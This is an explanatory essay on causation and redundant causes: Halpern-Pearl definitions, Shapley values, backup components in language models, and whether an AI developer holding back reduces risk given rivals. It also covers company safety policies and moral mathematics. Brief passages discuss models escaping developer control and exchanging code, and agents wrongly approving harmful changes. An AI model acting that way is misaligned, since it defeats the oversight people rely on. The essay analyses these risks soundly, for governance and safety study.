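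A person can also cause harm by removing a safeguard. In *Counterfactuals, Causation, and Preemption*, Collins describes a ball flying towards a window. Billy is about to catch it, but Suzy trips him and the window breaks. This is double prevention, because Suzy prevents Billy from preventing the damage. She never touches the ball, but the window would have survived if she had left him alone.

People are reluctant to call someone in Suzy's position a cause. Henne and O'Neill (2022) give the example of Mike, who knocks a bottle of beer, and Peter, who bumps into Jack just as Jack is about to catch it. The beer would not have spilled without both accidents, but philosophers and non-philosophers tend to judge that Mike caused the spill and Peter did not.

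One explanation is that the word "cause" has two meanings. Hall's *Two Concepts of Causation* distinguishes dependence from production, in which one event helps to generate another. Mike's knock produced the spill, which merely depended on Peter's. Skow (2023), in *Two Concepts of Double Prevention*, instead thinks that somebody who interrupts a prevention already under way causes the result, but somebody who blocks it before it begins does not. On this view, a man who pulls out a prop holding up a roof causes the roof to fall, but a man who stops a builder from putting the prop in place does not.

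Lewis was suspicious of such distinctions. Collins reports Lewis's example of a passenger who pulls the emergency cord on a train. The passenger can know that pulling the cord will stop the train without knowing whether it has air brakes, which work by double prevention, or vacuum brakes, which work by production.

Someone who wants to protect the window is in the passenger's position. Restraining Suzy works as well as restraining the person who threw the ball, whether or not we call her a cause of the breakage. But it works only if nobody else would have stopped Billy. Collins adds a friend, Biff, who will shove Billy aside if Suzy fails to trip him. The window then breaks whether or not anyone restrains Suzy.

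### A formal definition of an actual cause

In 2001, the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of causation that uses equations instead of informal stories. They revised it in 2005, and Halpern revised it again in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015). *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) calls the Halpern–Pearl definitions by far the most influential accounts of causation but recommends a different one.

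A causal model M consists of variables and equations for how each variable depends on others. The context u contains the background facts that determine the starting values. In the 2015 version, X = x, where X is one or more variables, is an actual cause of an outcome φ if it meets three conditions.

- **AC1:** (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) ∧ φ. The candidate cause and the outcome both actually happened.
- **AC2:** There is a set of variables W, with actual values w, and a different setting x′ of X, such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ. In words, the outcome would not have happened if X had been different and the variables in W had kept their actual values.
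- **AC3:** X is minimal, so no smaller part of it meets the other two conditions.

AC2 is a but-for test that lets us hold some of the facts fixed. It counts Suzy's throw as a cause of the bottle breaking. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, and if we hold that fact fixed, the bottle would have survived without Suzy's throw. No fact we can hold fixed gives the same result for Billy's throw.

Halpern's example of two redundant causes is a forest fire. Lightning strikes (L = 1), an arsonist drops a match (MD = 1), and either is enough to burn the forest down, so FF = max(L, MD). We can then apply the definition step by step:

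1. Set L to 0. The match still starts the fire, so FF = 1. Freezing MD does not help, because its actual value is 1. The lightning alone fails AC2.
2. Set MD to 0 instead. The lightning starts the fire, so the match alone fails too.
3. Set both to 0. Now FF = 0, so the pair passes AC2.
4. Neither member passes alone, so the pair is minimal and passes AC3.

The lightning and the match together are therefore the cause of the fire, and each is only part of that cause. If the fire had needed both, each would have been a cause in its own right.

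Under the two earlier versions, the lightning and the match each count as a cause even when either is enough, because those versions let us imagine that the arsonist dropped no match. *Overdetermining Causes* calls the view that redundant causes each count on their own "individualism" and the view that they count only together "collectivism". Whichever view is right about the word "cause", collectivism is more useful for prevention because it identifies a set of things that somebody would have to change to save the forest.

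The definition treats overdetermined safety in the same way. Suppose the assassin loses his nerve and never poisons the coffee, but the bodyguard adds the antidote anyway. On Halpern's definition, the antidote is part of a cause of the man's survival, though most people would deny that it saved his life. The other part is the assassin's restraint, because the man would have died only if the coffee had been poisoned and the antidote left out.

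Holding facts fixed can mislead someone trying to prevent a harm. A's shot counts as a cause of the dictator's death because we can hold fixed the fact that B did not fire. But if a bodyguard had stopped A, B would have fired, so somebody would have had to stop B too. If W, the set of facts held fixed, is empty, changing the cause X alone would have averted the harm. Otherwise, W may contain something that would have needed a separate intervention.

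Another of Halpern's cases shows the gap more clearly. A bodyguard puts an antidote in a man's coffee, and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is already there, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. If we hold the presence of the poison fixed, the man survives only because of the antidote, so all three versions of the definition count the antidote as a cause of his survival. But without the antidote, the assassin would not have added the poison, and the man would have survived anyway. Halpern accepts that his definition does not handle this case by itself, so he also uses judgements about what is normal.

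Whether an event counts as a full cause can also depend on how much detail the model includes. Halpern adds variables to the forest-fire model that record whether the fire came from lightning alone, the match alone, or both. The lightning and the match then each count as a full cause, since we can hold fixed the fact that the match did not start the fire alone. He sees this as an advantage, because someone who adds those variables presumably cares how the fire started. But a lightning rod would not have prevented the fire in either model.

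### How much responsibility does each cause have?

Under a definition that only sorts events into causes and non-causes, a vote in a landslide either counts as much as a decisive vote or doesn't count at all. In *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern instead give each cause a degree of responsibility of 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make it decisive. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each of the six votes for her is already decisive and has a responsibility of 1. If she wins by 11 to 0, five other votes would have to switch before any one vote was decisive, so each has a responsibility of 1/6.

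For the forest fire, k is 1 because the lightning would have been decisive if the arsonist had not dropped his match. The lightning therefore has a responsibility of 1/2, and so does the match. With ten redundant causes, each would have a responsibility of 1/10.

Preemption gives a different result. B never fired, so we can assume that he doesn't fire without changing anything that actually happened. For A's shot, k is therefore 0 and her responsibility is 1. That seems a fair judgement of A, but disabling her rifle would not have saved the dictator, because B would have fired instead.

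The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, is a rule for dividing the result of joint work. We imagine the contributors arriving one at a time and average what each one adds across all possible orders. If the lightning comes first, it adds the whole fire and the match adds nothing. If the match comes first, the reverse is true. Averaged over the two orders, each gets 1/2. The but-for test gives each 0, which leaves the whole fire unattributed.

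| Score for each of two causes | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | 0 | 1 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The Shapley values always add up to the whole result, but the other scores don't always do so. For example, when a fire needs both causes, each gets full credit for it under the but-for test, so the scores add up to twice the result.

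In the post *Shapley Values: Better Than Counterfactuals*, Nuño Sempere (2019) prefers the Shapley value partly because counterfactuals can give contributors too much or too little credit. If several charities are all needed for one success and each claims all of it, they count the same good several times. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, so the world would have had it even if one of them had not invented it, but it would be odd to conclude that neither achieved anything. Shapley values divide the credit among the contributors.

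This is a good argument about accounting, but it does not follow that people should choose the act with the highest Shapley value. Suppose an inspector can visit either a reactor or a dam. A colleague will visit the reactor, and one visit is enough to prevent an accident there that would kill 100 people. Nobody else will visit the dam, where her visit would prevent an accident that would kill 30. Her Shapley value is 50 lives if she joins her colleague at the reactor and 30 if she goes to the dam. But joining her colleague saves no additional lives and leaves 30 people to die at the dam.

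A defender of Shapley values could answer that counterfactual reasoning is dangerous when everybody uses it. If each inspector assumes that the other will visit the reactor, both go to the dam and 100 people die. But the mistake is in what they assumed about each other. If they talked and compared joint plans, they would see that sending one inspector to each site saves all 130.

A more basic problem is that the table gives two redundant causes the same Shapley values as two jointly necessary causes, though the two cases call for different interventions. Removing one cause prevents the fire if both are needed, but not if either alone is enough.

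Shapley values can still point to a promising place to intervene. In the process with minimal cut sets XY and XZ, the shared step X has a Shapley value of 2/3 if all three events occur, while Y and Z have 1/6 each. But blocking Y alone would prevent none of the harm, despite Y's value of 1/6, because X and Z would still produce it.

### Redundant causes inside AI systems

Researchers who want to know which part of a neural network produces a behaviour often disable one part at a time and see whether the behaviour changes. This is a but-for test, and it can miss a part that produces the behaviour if another part would produce the same behaviour once the first is disabled.

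*Interpretability in the Wild* (Kevin Wang and colleagues, 2022) examines how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Attention heads are components that move information between positions in a text, and the researchers found several that copied the right name to the end of the sentence. When they disabled these heads, other heads that had done little of this work took over. The backup heads resemble assassin B, who acts only when A does not.

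Tom McGrath and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in another language model and named it the "hydra effect". When they disabled one attention layer, another layer compensated. Someone who disabled a single component and saw little change might wrongly conclude that it had played no part in the original behaviour. If the behaviour were dangerous, removing the component identified as its cause might not eliminate the danger.

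Testing components together can reveal the redundancy, but the number of tests grows quickly with the size of the group. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. So before they start testing, researchers need some idea of which components might replace one another.

Groups of AI agents can have the same problem. Suppose two agents review a change to a computer program, a third installs it if either reviewer approves, and both reviewers wrongly approve a harmful change. If an investigator replays the incident with only one reviewer corrected, the third agent still installs the change, whichever reviewer she corrects. Testing one reviewer at a time would therefore suggest that neither caused the harm. As with the lightning and the match, she finds the cause only when she corrects both together.

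She might do better to alter the rule that connects them. If the third agent installed a change only when both reviewers approved, correcting either reviewer would have prevented the harm, because it would have required both approvals.

### Blame and prediction

Hitchcock distinguishes the structure of a situation, meaning the equations that describe what would happen under various changes, from the judgement that a particular event caused a particular outcome. These examples tend to blur this distinction. He argues that the structure is enough to predict which interventions would save the victim, and that judgements about particular causes matter mainly for deciding afterwards who was responsible.

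Hitchcock made a related argument in *Of Humean Bondage* (2003). In his example, a captain shouts "fire!" to order his assistant to shoot a man. The man hears the shout, ducks, and survives. Hitchcock asked colleagues whether the shout caused the man to survive. Many had no clear opinion, and the rest were evenly divided. But they had no reason to disagree about the facts. Without the shout, nobody would have fired and the man would have been safe. Knowing whether the shout "really" caused his survival would not help anybody decide what to do.

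Someone trying to prevent a harm sometimes needs to separate the different effects of one act. Hitchcock discusses older birth control pills, which could cause blood clots but also prevented pregnancy, itself a cause of clots. For some women, taking the pill lowered the overall risk of clots. A woman deciding whether to take it to avoid clots needed to know this net effect. A company trying to make a safer pill needed to know about the harmful effect separately, because it might be able to remove that effect.

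If we excused everyone whose crime somebody else would have committed, two assassins could both escape punishment because each was ready to kill the victim if the other didn't. Holding A fully responsible may also discourage future assassins, which could be a good reason to do it even though stopping her would not have saved this dictator.

Someone choosing an intervention needs to predict what would happen if she acted and if she didn't, including how each backup cause would respond. If her action alone would change nothing, she can look for the smallest set of changes that would avert the harm and ask who could make the others. For example, the bodyguard can disable A's rifle if a colleague is ready to deal with B.

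## If one AI developer holds back, will another cause the harm anyway?

A company that withholds a dangerous AI model may be like the guard who disables A's rifle while B waits to fire. If a rival releases a model with the same capabilities, the harm may happen anyway. This is called replacement, where another actor does what the first refrained from doing, with the same effect.

Suppose that releasing a model would add a risk p of catastrophe, and that if its developer held back, another would supply the same capability with probability r. The added risk is p if the developer releases the model and rp if it does not, so holding back reduces the risk by p − rp, or p(1 − r). If another developer is certain to supply the capability, holding back does not reduce the risk at all, and if p is 2% and r is 90%, it reduces the risk by only 0.2 percentage points.

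The formula assumes that the rival's model would be exactly as dangerous, and that two such models are no more dangerous than one. The second assumption can be reasonable for deliberate misuse, because a terrorist who needs an AI model's help to build a biological weapon may need only one. But if the danger is that a model escapes its developer's control, each new model is another chance for that to happen.

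### When each model can fail separately

Suppose five developers each release a model, and each model has an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. If one developer withdraws, the risk falls to 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8%. The withdrawal lowers the risk by about 1.8 percentage points, even though the other four developers carry on. The reduction is slightly less than 2 points because one of the other models might cause a catastrophe anyway.

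If all five models shared a flaw that would make them fail together, the total risk would be only 2%, and one withdrawal would remove none of it. The calculation also assumes that nobody enters the market to take the fifth developer's place. A rival that would have released its model in any case is not a replacement for the one withdrawn. With two developers, each with a model that carries a 2% risk, the first can reduce the total risk by holding back in only one of four cases:

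| What the rival does | One model is enough for the harm | Each model can fail separately |
|---|---|---|
| Releases its model in any case | 0 | 1.96 points |
| Releases its model only if the first developer holds back | 0 | 0 |

People who say "somebody else will build it anyway" often mean that rivals are already building it. If each model can fail separately, that is no reason for another developer to go ahead, because its model would add to the risk from the rivals' models.

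Harms such as bad medical advice depend on how many people use a model. If a company withdraws its model, its customers may move to a rival's. If they all move to an equally risky model, just as many people are exposed as before.

### Fixed and moving baselines

AI companies often discuss replacement in terms of marginal risk, the risk that one product or act adds to a stated baseline. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief for the London-based Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) think this approach is generally sensible because the risk a model adds is easier to estimate than the total risk. The baseline could be what people can do without AI, the models available in 2023, the company's own previous model, or a competitor's model.

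Whether a model passes can depend on the choice of baseline. Suppose companies release ten models one after another, each adding one percentage point to the risk of catastrophe, and a rule forbids any model with a marginal risk above two points.

- With a fixed baseline, each model is compared with the world before the first release. By the third release, the risk is three points above the baseline, so the third model fails.
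- With a moving baseline, each model is compared with the world just before its own release. Every model adds one point, so all ten pass and the total risk rises by ten points.

The moving baseline measures what the tenth company's own choice would change. If that company held back, nine of the ten points would remain. But under a rule that uses only this baseline, a regulator can approve each deployment individually even though it would have rejected the whole series, which is the problem Vredenburgh described.

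Williams and colleagues say that using a competitor as the baseline is unusual. European transport regulators may require a new system to be at least as safe as existing ones, but an airline could hardly persuade its regulator to relax safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers. In biology, people do sometimes reason that if several laboratories already work with a virus, one more may add little risk. But those laboratories are regulated much more strictly than AI companies.

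### What the companies' policies allow

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, which describe the AI capabilities they consider dangerous and how they plan to manage them. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these organisations explicitly or implicitly considered risk relative to competitors' models in their frameworks. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

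OpenAI's framework at that time allowed it to relax its safeguards if another developer released a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to rigorously confirm the release and judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

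Meta's framework, also as of October 2025, counted a model as a critical risk only if a particular threat "would not occur without this particular model". This but-for test misses redundant causes. If two companies' models could each guide an attacker through the same attack, neither would count as a critical risk, even though the attacker would fail if both companies withheld their models.

Google DeepMind said that some safeguards would do much less good unless the whole industry adopted them. Microsoft compared its models with tools already available, including models that anyone can download. Amazon compared its models with public research and existing tools, which might include other companies' models.

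Anthropic has changed its position the most. Its first policy, in 2023, let it loosen its restrictions in response to a competitor only in an extreme emergency. From October 2024, it could lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards. In February 2026, it rewrote the policy and dropped its commitment to pause if it could not make its models safe enough.

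Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in the version that took effect in July 2026, justifies the change in policy as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. The world could then be less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

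The claim that holding back increases the risk is stronger than the claim that a pause achieves nothing. Suppose the careful developer's model carries a 2% risk of catastrophe and the model that would replace it carries a 3% risk. If the chance of replacement is 90%, holding back raises the risk from 2% to 2.7%. With these figures, holding back increases the risk whenever the chance of replacement is above two thirds.

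A pause could also backfire even if no one replaces the developer that pauses. If one of the five developers withdrew, and the other four became careless enough for their risks to rise from 2% to 2.5% each, the total risk would return to about 9.6%. Whether this would happen depends on how much the careful developer influences the others.

Anthropic still commits to delaying its work in some circumstances. These commitments concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its researchers or make AI progress dramatically faster:

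- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This lasts only as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall efforts to reduce risk, and will delay if necessary.

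Neither commitment applies if a careless competitor is close behind, which is when another developer seems most likely to cause the harm anyway. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it does not promise to.

It has also added a check on its own use of the replacement argument. If it concludes that AI systems such as its own pose a high risk across the industry, and goes ahead partly because the risk it adds is lower, it must explain in a report how it compared itself with competitors and what it did to press for regulation. If the comparison is a major factor in the decision, the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must approve the report.

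Anthropic does use a fixed baseline elsewhere in the policy. It considers whether a model could replace a world-leading specialist whom a weapons team would otherwise have to recruit. As an example of a baseline for this comparison, Anthropic gives a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. With this baseline, a model can count as dangerous even if a competitor already offers one just as good.

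### Can a company tell that its safeguards make no difference?

To justify lowering its safeguards on these grounds, a company needs to show that a competitor's model is capable enough to be dangerous, that the competitor's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering the company's own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk. Williams and colleagues argue that each of these is hard to show.

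Companies struggle to measure what even their own models can do. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stronger protections without having determined whether the model needed them. A company usually knows less about a competitor's model, and may have to rely on publicity that exaggerates the model's abilities. It may also underestimate the competitor's safeguards, because developers keep some of them secret. Both errors make lowering its own safeguards seem safer, and competitive pressure gives the company a motive to make these errors.

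Even with perfect information about the competitor, the total risk might still rise. In the case of the terrorist who wants to build a biological weapon, lowering a second company's safeguards is harmless only if several conditions hold:

- **He knows about the other model.** Williams and colleagues consider this questionable, because he might try only a famous model and never hear of a less protected one.
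- **He can easily switch to it.** They think switching is probably easy in most cases, but a downloadable model may need expensive hardware and technical skill.
- **He gains nothing from using both.** They consider this unlikely, because models may have different strengths.

The argument is weaker still for accidents and loss of control. Williams and colleagues suggest that two models, each with a 1% chance of a loss-of-control event, could together carry twice the risk of one, and that escaped models might exchange code or make one another's behaviour worse. If so, withdrawing one model would remove more risk than that model poses on its own.

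Williams and colleagues also expect repeated use of the argument to erode safety standards. One careless developer could cause the others to quickly lower their safeguards to keep up. Or many small reductions could each seem acceptable but add up to a large risk, as in the ten releases.

They compare this to the case of a worker at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each company could say that he would have become ill even without exposure at its mine. To save him, four of the five companies would have had to protect him. In some jurisdictions, courts would hold every company liable, which gives each one a reason to protect its workers whatever the others do.

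### Was Anthropic right to change its policy?

The companies have reasons to consider their competitors. Safeguards cost money and take time, and a company that spends heavily on measures that barely reduce the total risk could have used those resources elsewhere. It may also lose customers to less careful competitors. But a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI commentary, Williams and Freund say they first reacted rather negatively to the February change but became more positive as they studied it. They think the collective action problem is real, and that honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company would not keep. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. They also welcome the new risk reports, in which Anthropic has to explain why it went ahead with its models, including some it uses only internally.

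They worry most that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also worry that other companies will weaken their promises without becoming more transparent, and that Anthropic still largely judges its own progress. They say that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. They conclude that the overall effect depends on how Anthropic carries out the policy and how other companies respond.

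They also point out a less obvious change in the default. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from a high level of protection and could lower it if competitors did not match it. Now it starts from a lower level and will go higher only if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. This matters because companies know little about one another. The new default does not require stronger safeguards when Anthropic is unsure what its competitors are doing, whereas the old one favoured them.

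The old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had become dangerous, because admitting it could force the company to adopt costly safeguards or pause. But the blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had relied on the old promises, and that breaking them made it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another later.

### What rivals did in 2026

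On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called on the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up with AI capabilities (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He proposed that outside evaluators have the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democratic countries coordinate, and that governments seek a wider international agreement. Anthropic committed to the first of these steps without waiting for anyone else.

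*Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that companies needed to "pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". He later added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could choose not to release new capabilities, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

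Altman matched the specific commitment Anthropic had already made, but neither reply included a date or an amount for a slowdown. The evaluators may also have received less access than the two companies promised. The same blogger says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) that neither company gave them the full access of an employee, partly to protect its intellectual property.

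On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January. He said no incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). He called the six-week delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another.

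The pause was only partial. Anthropic postponed the general release of some advanced models that did not meet its standards, but it continued smaller research projects. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* notes that the company had announced two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November.

A few hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a statement proposing flexible limits on how far AI should be allowed to surpass human intelligence, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Such limits might matter a great deal later, but they would not stop OpenAI from using Anthropic's six-week pause to get ahead.

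We can learn little from these events about the probability of replacement. To estimate it, we would need to know what OpenAI and other developers would have done if Anthropic had trained its model on schedule. If they carried on with their existing plans, they were not replacing Anthropic's model. A competitor bringing forward a model because of the delay would be better evidence of replacement. But Anthropic announced the delay only at the end of November, and outsiders can rarely see when a company changes its training plans.

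OpenAI also paused some of its training during 2026, and Anthropic still announced its two models in November. Large models take months to develop, so Anthropic might well have announced them even if OpenAI had not paused. The announcement is therefore weak evidence that one developer will replace another that holds back.

Anthropic postponed a major training run by six weeks shortly after listing its shares on the stock market, and the shares rose by 15.9% on the day it announced the delay. This is evidence that competition does not make every voluntary delay impossible. However, a share price can move for many reasons on a single day, and a six-week delay is a poor guide to what would happen in a year-long pause.

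### Weakest links and best shots

How much one developer can achieve alone depends on how its actions combine with other developers' actions. When each model can fail separately, every developer's risk adds to the total. Economists distinguish weakest-link problems, in which the smallest effort decides the outcome, from best-shot problems, in which the greatest effort does.

Suppose each landowner on an island builds the section of sea wall in front of their own land. The sea comes in at the lowest section, so raising another section does not keep the island dry. Deliberate misuse of AI is a similar weakest-link problem if attackers can find and use the least protected model. If three equally capable models block 99%, 95% and 60% of misuse attempts, an attacker who chooses the third succeeds 40% of the time.

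Improving the first model's safeguards from 99% to 99.9% would not change the attacker's chance of success, but improving the third model's from 60% to 95% would reduce it to 5%. The least careful developer therefore cannot use the replacement argument as an excuse, because its own safeguards determine the risk. The other two developers can use it only if attackers are able to find and use the weakest model.

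Safety research can be a best-shot problem. If one developer finds a reliable way to detect deception by AI models and publishes it, every developer can use it. This is part of the case for staying at the front of the field. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which competitors adopt Anthropic's technical discoveries and copy its responsible practices to attract staff. But a discovery helps only if other developers use it, so the weakest developer may still be unsafe.

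Amodei acknowledges that leading the field also speeds it up. He says a company that is not in the lead can still get others to raise their standards, though less effectively. This weakens the argument against one developer pausing alone, because a careful developer that lost its lead would keep some of its influence.

When a dangerous capability first exists depends on the fastest developer. If the leader is three months ahead and pauses for a year, the capability arrives at most three months later, unless the others slow down too. If a developer that is already behind pauses, the capability arrives no later. Either pause could still reduce the total risk if each model can fail separately.

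### A pause as a signal or a condition

A pause can also change what competitors do. If one of the five developers withdraws and persuades one other to do the same, the total risk falls from 9.6% to 5.9%, about twice the reduction the first developer could achieve alone.

Suppose two developers are each deciding whether to adopt strict safeguards, which would mean giving up 1 unit. If both do, each gains 3 units from living in a safer world, for a net gain of 2. If only one does, attackers use the other's model, so the strict developer loses 1 unit and the lax one neither gains nor loses. Each developer therefore prefers to make the same choice as the other.

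Let q be one developer's estimate of the probability that the other will be strict. The first developer's expected gain from being strict is 3q − 1, so it should be strict if q is above one third. If q starts at 0.2, it will stay lax. A pause by the other developer might act as a signal that raises q to 0.5, which would make strict safeguards worth adopting even though neither company's technology had changed.

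A signal is more convincing if a company that did not care about safety would not send it. Williams and Freund think that a pause under Anthropic's old policy would have been a credible sign that the company took the risks seriously, and might have prompted others to act. They doubt that acknowledging a high risk in a report while defending a release would have the same effect.

A commitment is less persuasive when it requires little sacrifice. Alongside the delay, Anthropic said it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier of AI capabilities before using it in research to improve future models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of models may be enough to reach extremely dangerous capabilities, in which case the waiting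 periods would total only 84 days.

A developer can also promise to hold back if others do, so that it doesn't pay for strict safeguards that nobody else adopts. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is an example. But if every company waits for another to go first, none will hold back. Each company also has to be able to check what the others are doing, which is one reason independent evaluators could be useful even if they never find a dangerous model.

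Signals and conditional promises are less useful if a developer gains by being lax while others are strict. If a lax developer could gain 4 units by taking a strict competitor's customers, it would prefer to be lax whatever it expected the competitor to do, and would be tempted to break any promise. A law that applied to every developer could remove this temptation. Amodei proposes one that would include an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a new model to improve the next.

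Amodei still opposes a complete pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. In his essay on Amodei's second article, thezvi asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. If everyone complied, no competitor would take Anthropic's place. But Amodei also says that AI will bring great benefits and can be built safely, and those would be arguments against pausing even if there were no such competitor.

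## Is an action worth taking if it will probably make no difference?

A donor who pays for a single vaccine, a voter in a large election and a developer that holds back may all have to accept that their action will probably not change the outcome. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover imagines a hundred armed bandits who raid a village and each eat one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. They begin to feel guilty, so on the next raid each bandit takes one bean from every bowl, since nobody would notice the loss of a single bean. The villagers again have no lunch, but each bandit can claim that he left nobody noticeably hungrier.

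### Judging acts as a set

Derek Parfit took up Glover's problem. Parfit (1984), in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, describes errors that people make when they judge one person's part in a collective result:

- dividing the total equally among the contributors and treating each share as what that person achieved
- looking only at the effects of the single act, and not at the set of acts it belongs to
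- ignoring very small chances
- ignoring very small effects on very many people
- ignoring effects that nobody can perceive.

Parfit's best-known case concerns a thousand wounded men dying of thirst in the desert. Each of a thousand other people can add a pint of water to a cart, and the water will be shared equally among the wounded. One pint gives each man a thousandth of a pint more, which he will not notice, but a thousand pints relieve everyone's thirst. He concludes that an act can be right or wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together help or harm people. Shrader-Frechette (1987) thinks that probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers use to add up small risks, deals with such cases better than Parfit's framework.

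Parfit's view also covers the two assassins whose bullets reach the dictator at the same instant, because their shots together killed him. Petersson, in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, replies that each shot in such a case is causally connected to the death in some other way, and that this connection may be what makes the shot wrong. Katz similarly argues that a purchase can help cause a harm without making a difference to it.

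But someone deciding where to spend an hour or a thousand pounds can't tell what her own act would add just from knowing that it belongs to a set of acts. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, argues that any adequate account has to show how an individual choice could influence the outcome, and that other moral considerations can only build on this. Parfit (1988) himself changed his mind in *What We Together Do*, where he says that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to the effects of what people do together.

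### One purchase in twenty-five

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, argues that in many of these cases one person's act has a small chance of making a large difference. His main example is a shopper considering buying a factory-farmed chicken. Suppose the butcher orders a crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most purchases then change nothing, but the shopper has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more chickens. On average, her purchase leads to 1/25 × 25 = 1 more chicken being ordered, the same as if the butcher replaced each chicken when he sold it.

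A shopper doesn't need to know how many chickens the butcher orders at a time. If he orders T chickens after every T sales, her purchase has a 1/T chance of triggering an order of T chickens, so its average effect is one chicken. Kagan assumes that a chicken suffers more on a factory farm than the shopper gains by eating it, so he concludes that she should not buy it, even though her purchase will probably make no difference.

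Kagan then corrects a mistake in this simple version. Suppose 67 people buy chickens today. The 50th purchase prompts the butcher to order a second crate. But if that customer had stayed home, the next one would have made the 50th purchase and the butcher would still have ordered two crates, so none of the 67 made a difference. If exactly 50 people had bought chickens, every one of them would have made a difference, because with 49 sales the butcher would have ordered only one crate.

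The shopper's act changes the outcome only if the day's total is an exact multiple of 25. If she has no idea what the total will be, the chance of that is 1 in 25. This is her pivotal chance, the probability that her act changes the outcome.

Kagan's argument depends on the buyer not knowing how many other people will buy chickens. He imagines a reliable informant who tells her that exactly 66 others will do so today. She then knows her purchase will change nothing, and Kagan accepts that his argument no longer gives her a reason not to buy.

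### Can buffers absorb the effect?

Budolfson (2018) argues in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* that we usually know enough to put the chance of being pivotal far below Kagan's figure. He describes Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000. Richard will print 25,000 next month if he sells more than 18,000 this month. The T-shirts cost so little to make that he doesn't mind having thousands left over. One purchase could trigger 5,000 more T-shirts, but only if other customers buy exactly 18,000, which is extremely unlikely.

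The result depends on what the buyer believes about other people's purchases. The middle two rows below assume she expects about 15,000 sales and her uncertainty follows a normal distribution (a bell curve).

| What the buyer believes about the other sales | Pivotal chance | Average number of extra T-shirts |
|---|---|---|
| Any number from 15,001 to 20,000 is equally likely | 1 in 5,000 | 1 |
| About 15,000, with a standard deviation of 2,000 | About 1 in 15,000 | About 0.3 |
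| About 15,000, with a standard deviation of 500 | About 1 in 80 billion | Almost 0 |
| Exactly 18,000 | 1 | 5,000 |

Budolfson argues that the meat trade resembles Richard's business. Shops and wholesalers throw away some of their meat or sell it for dog food, and this waste acts as a buffer at every stage between the shopper and the farm. Nefsky raised a similar doubt in an earlier reply to Kagan, quoted in *Counting Your Chickens* (Isaacs, Lerner and Russell 2022). She thinks a factory farm most likely produces as many chickens as its space and money allow. If one butcher orders fewer, the distributor may look for another customer.

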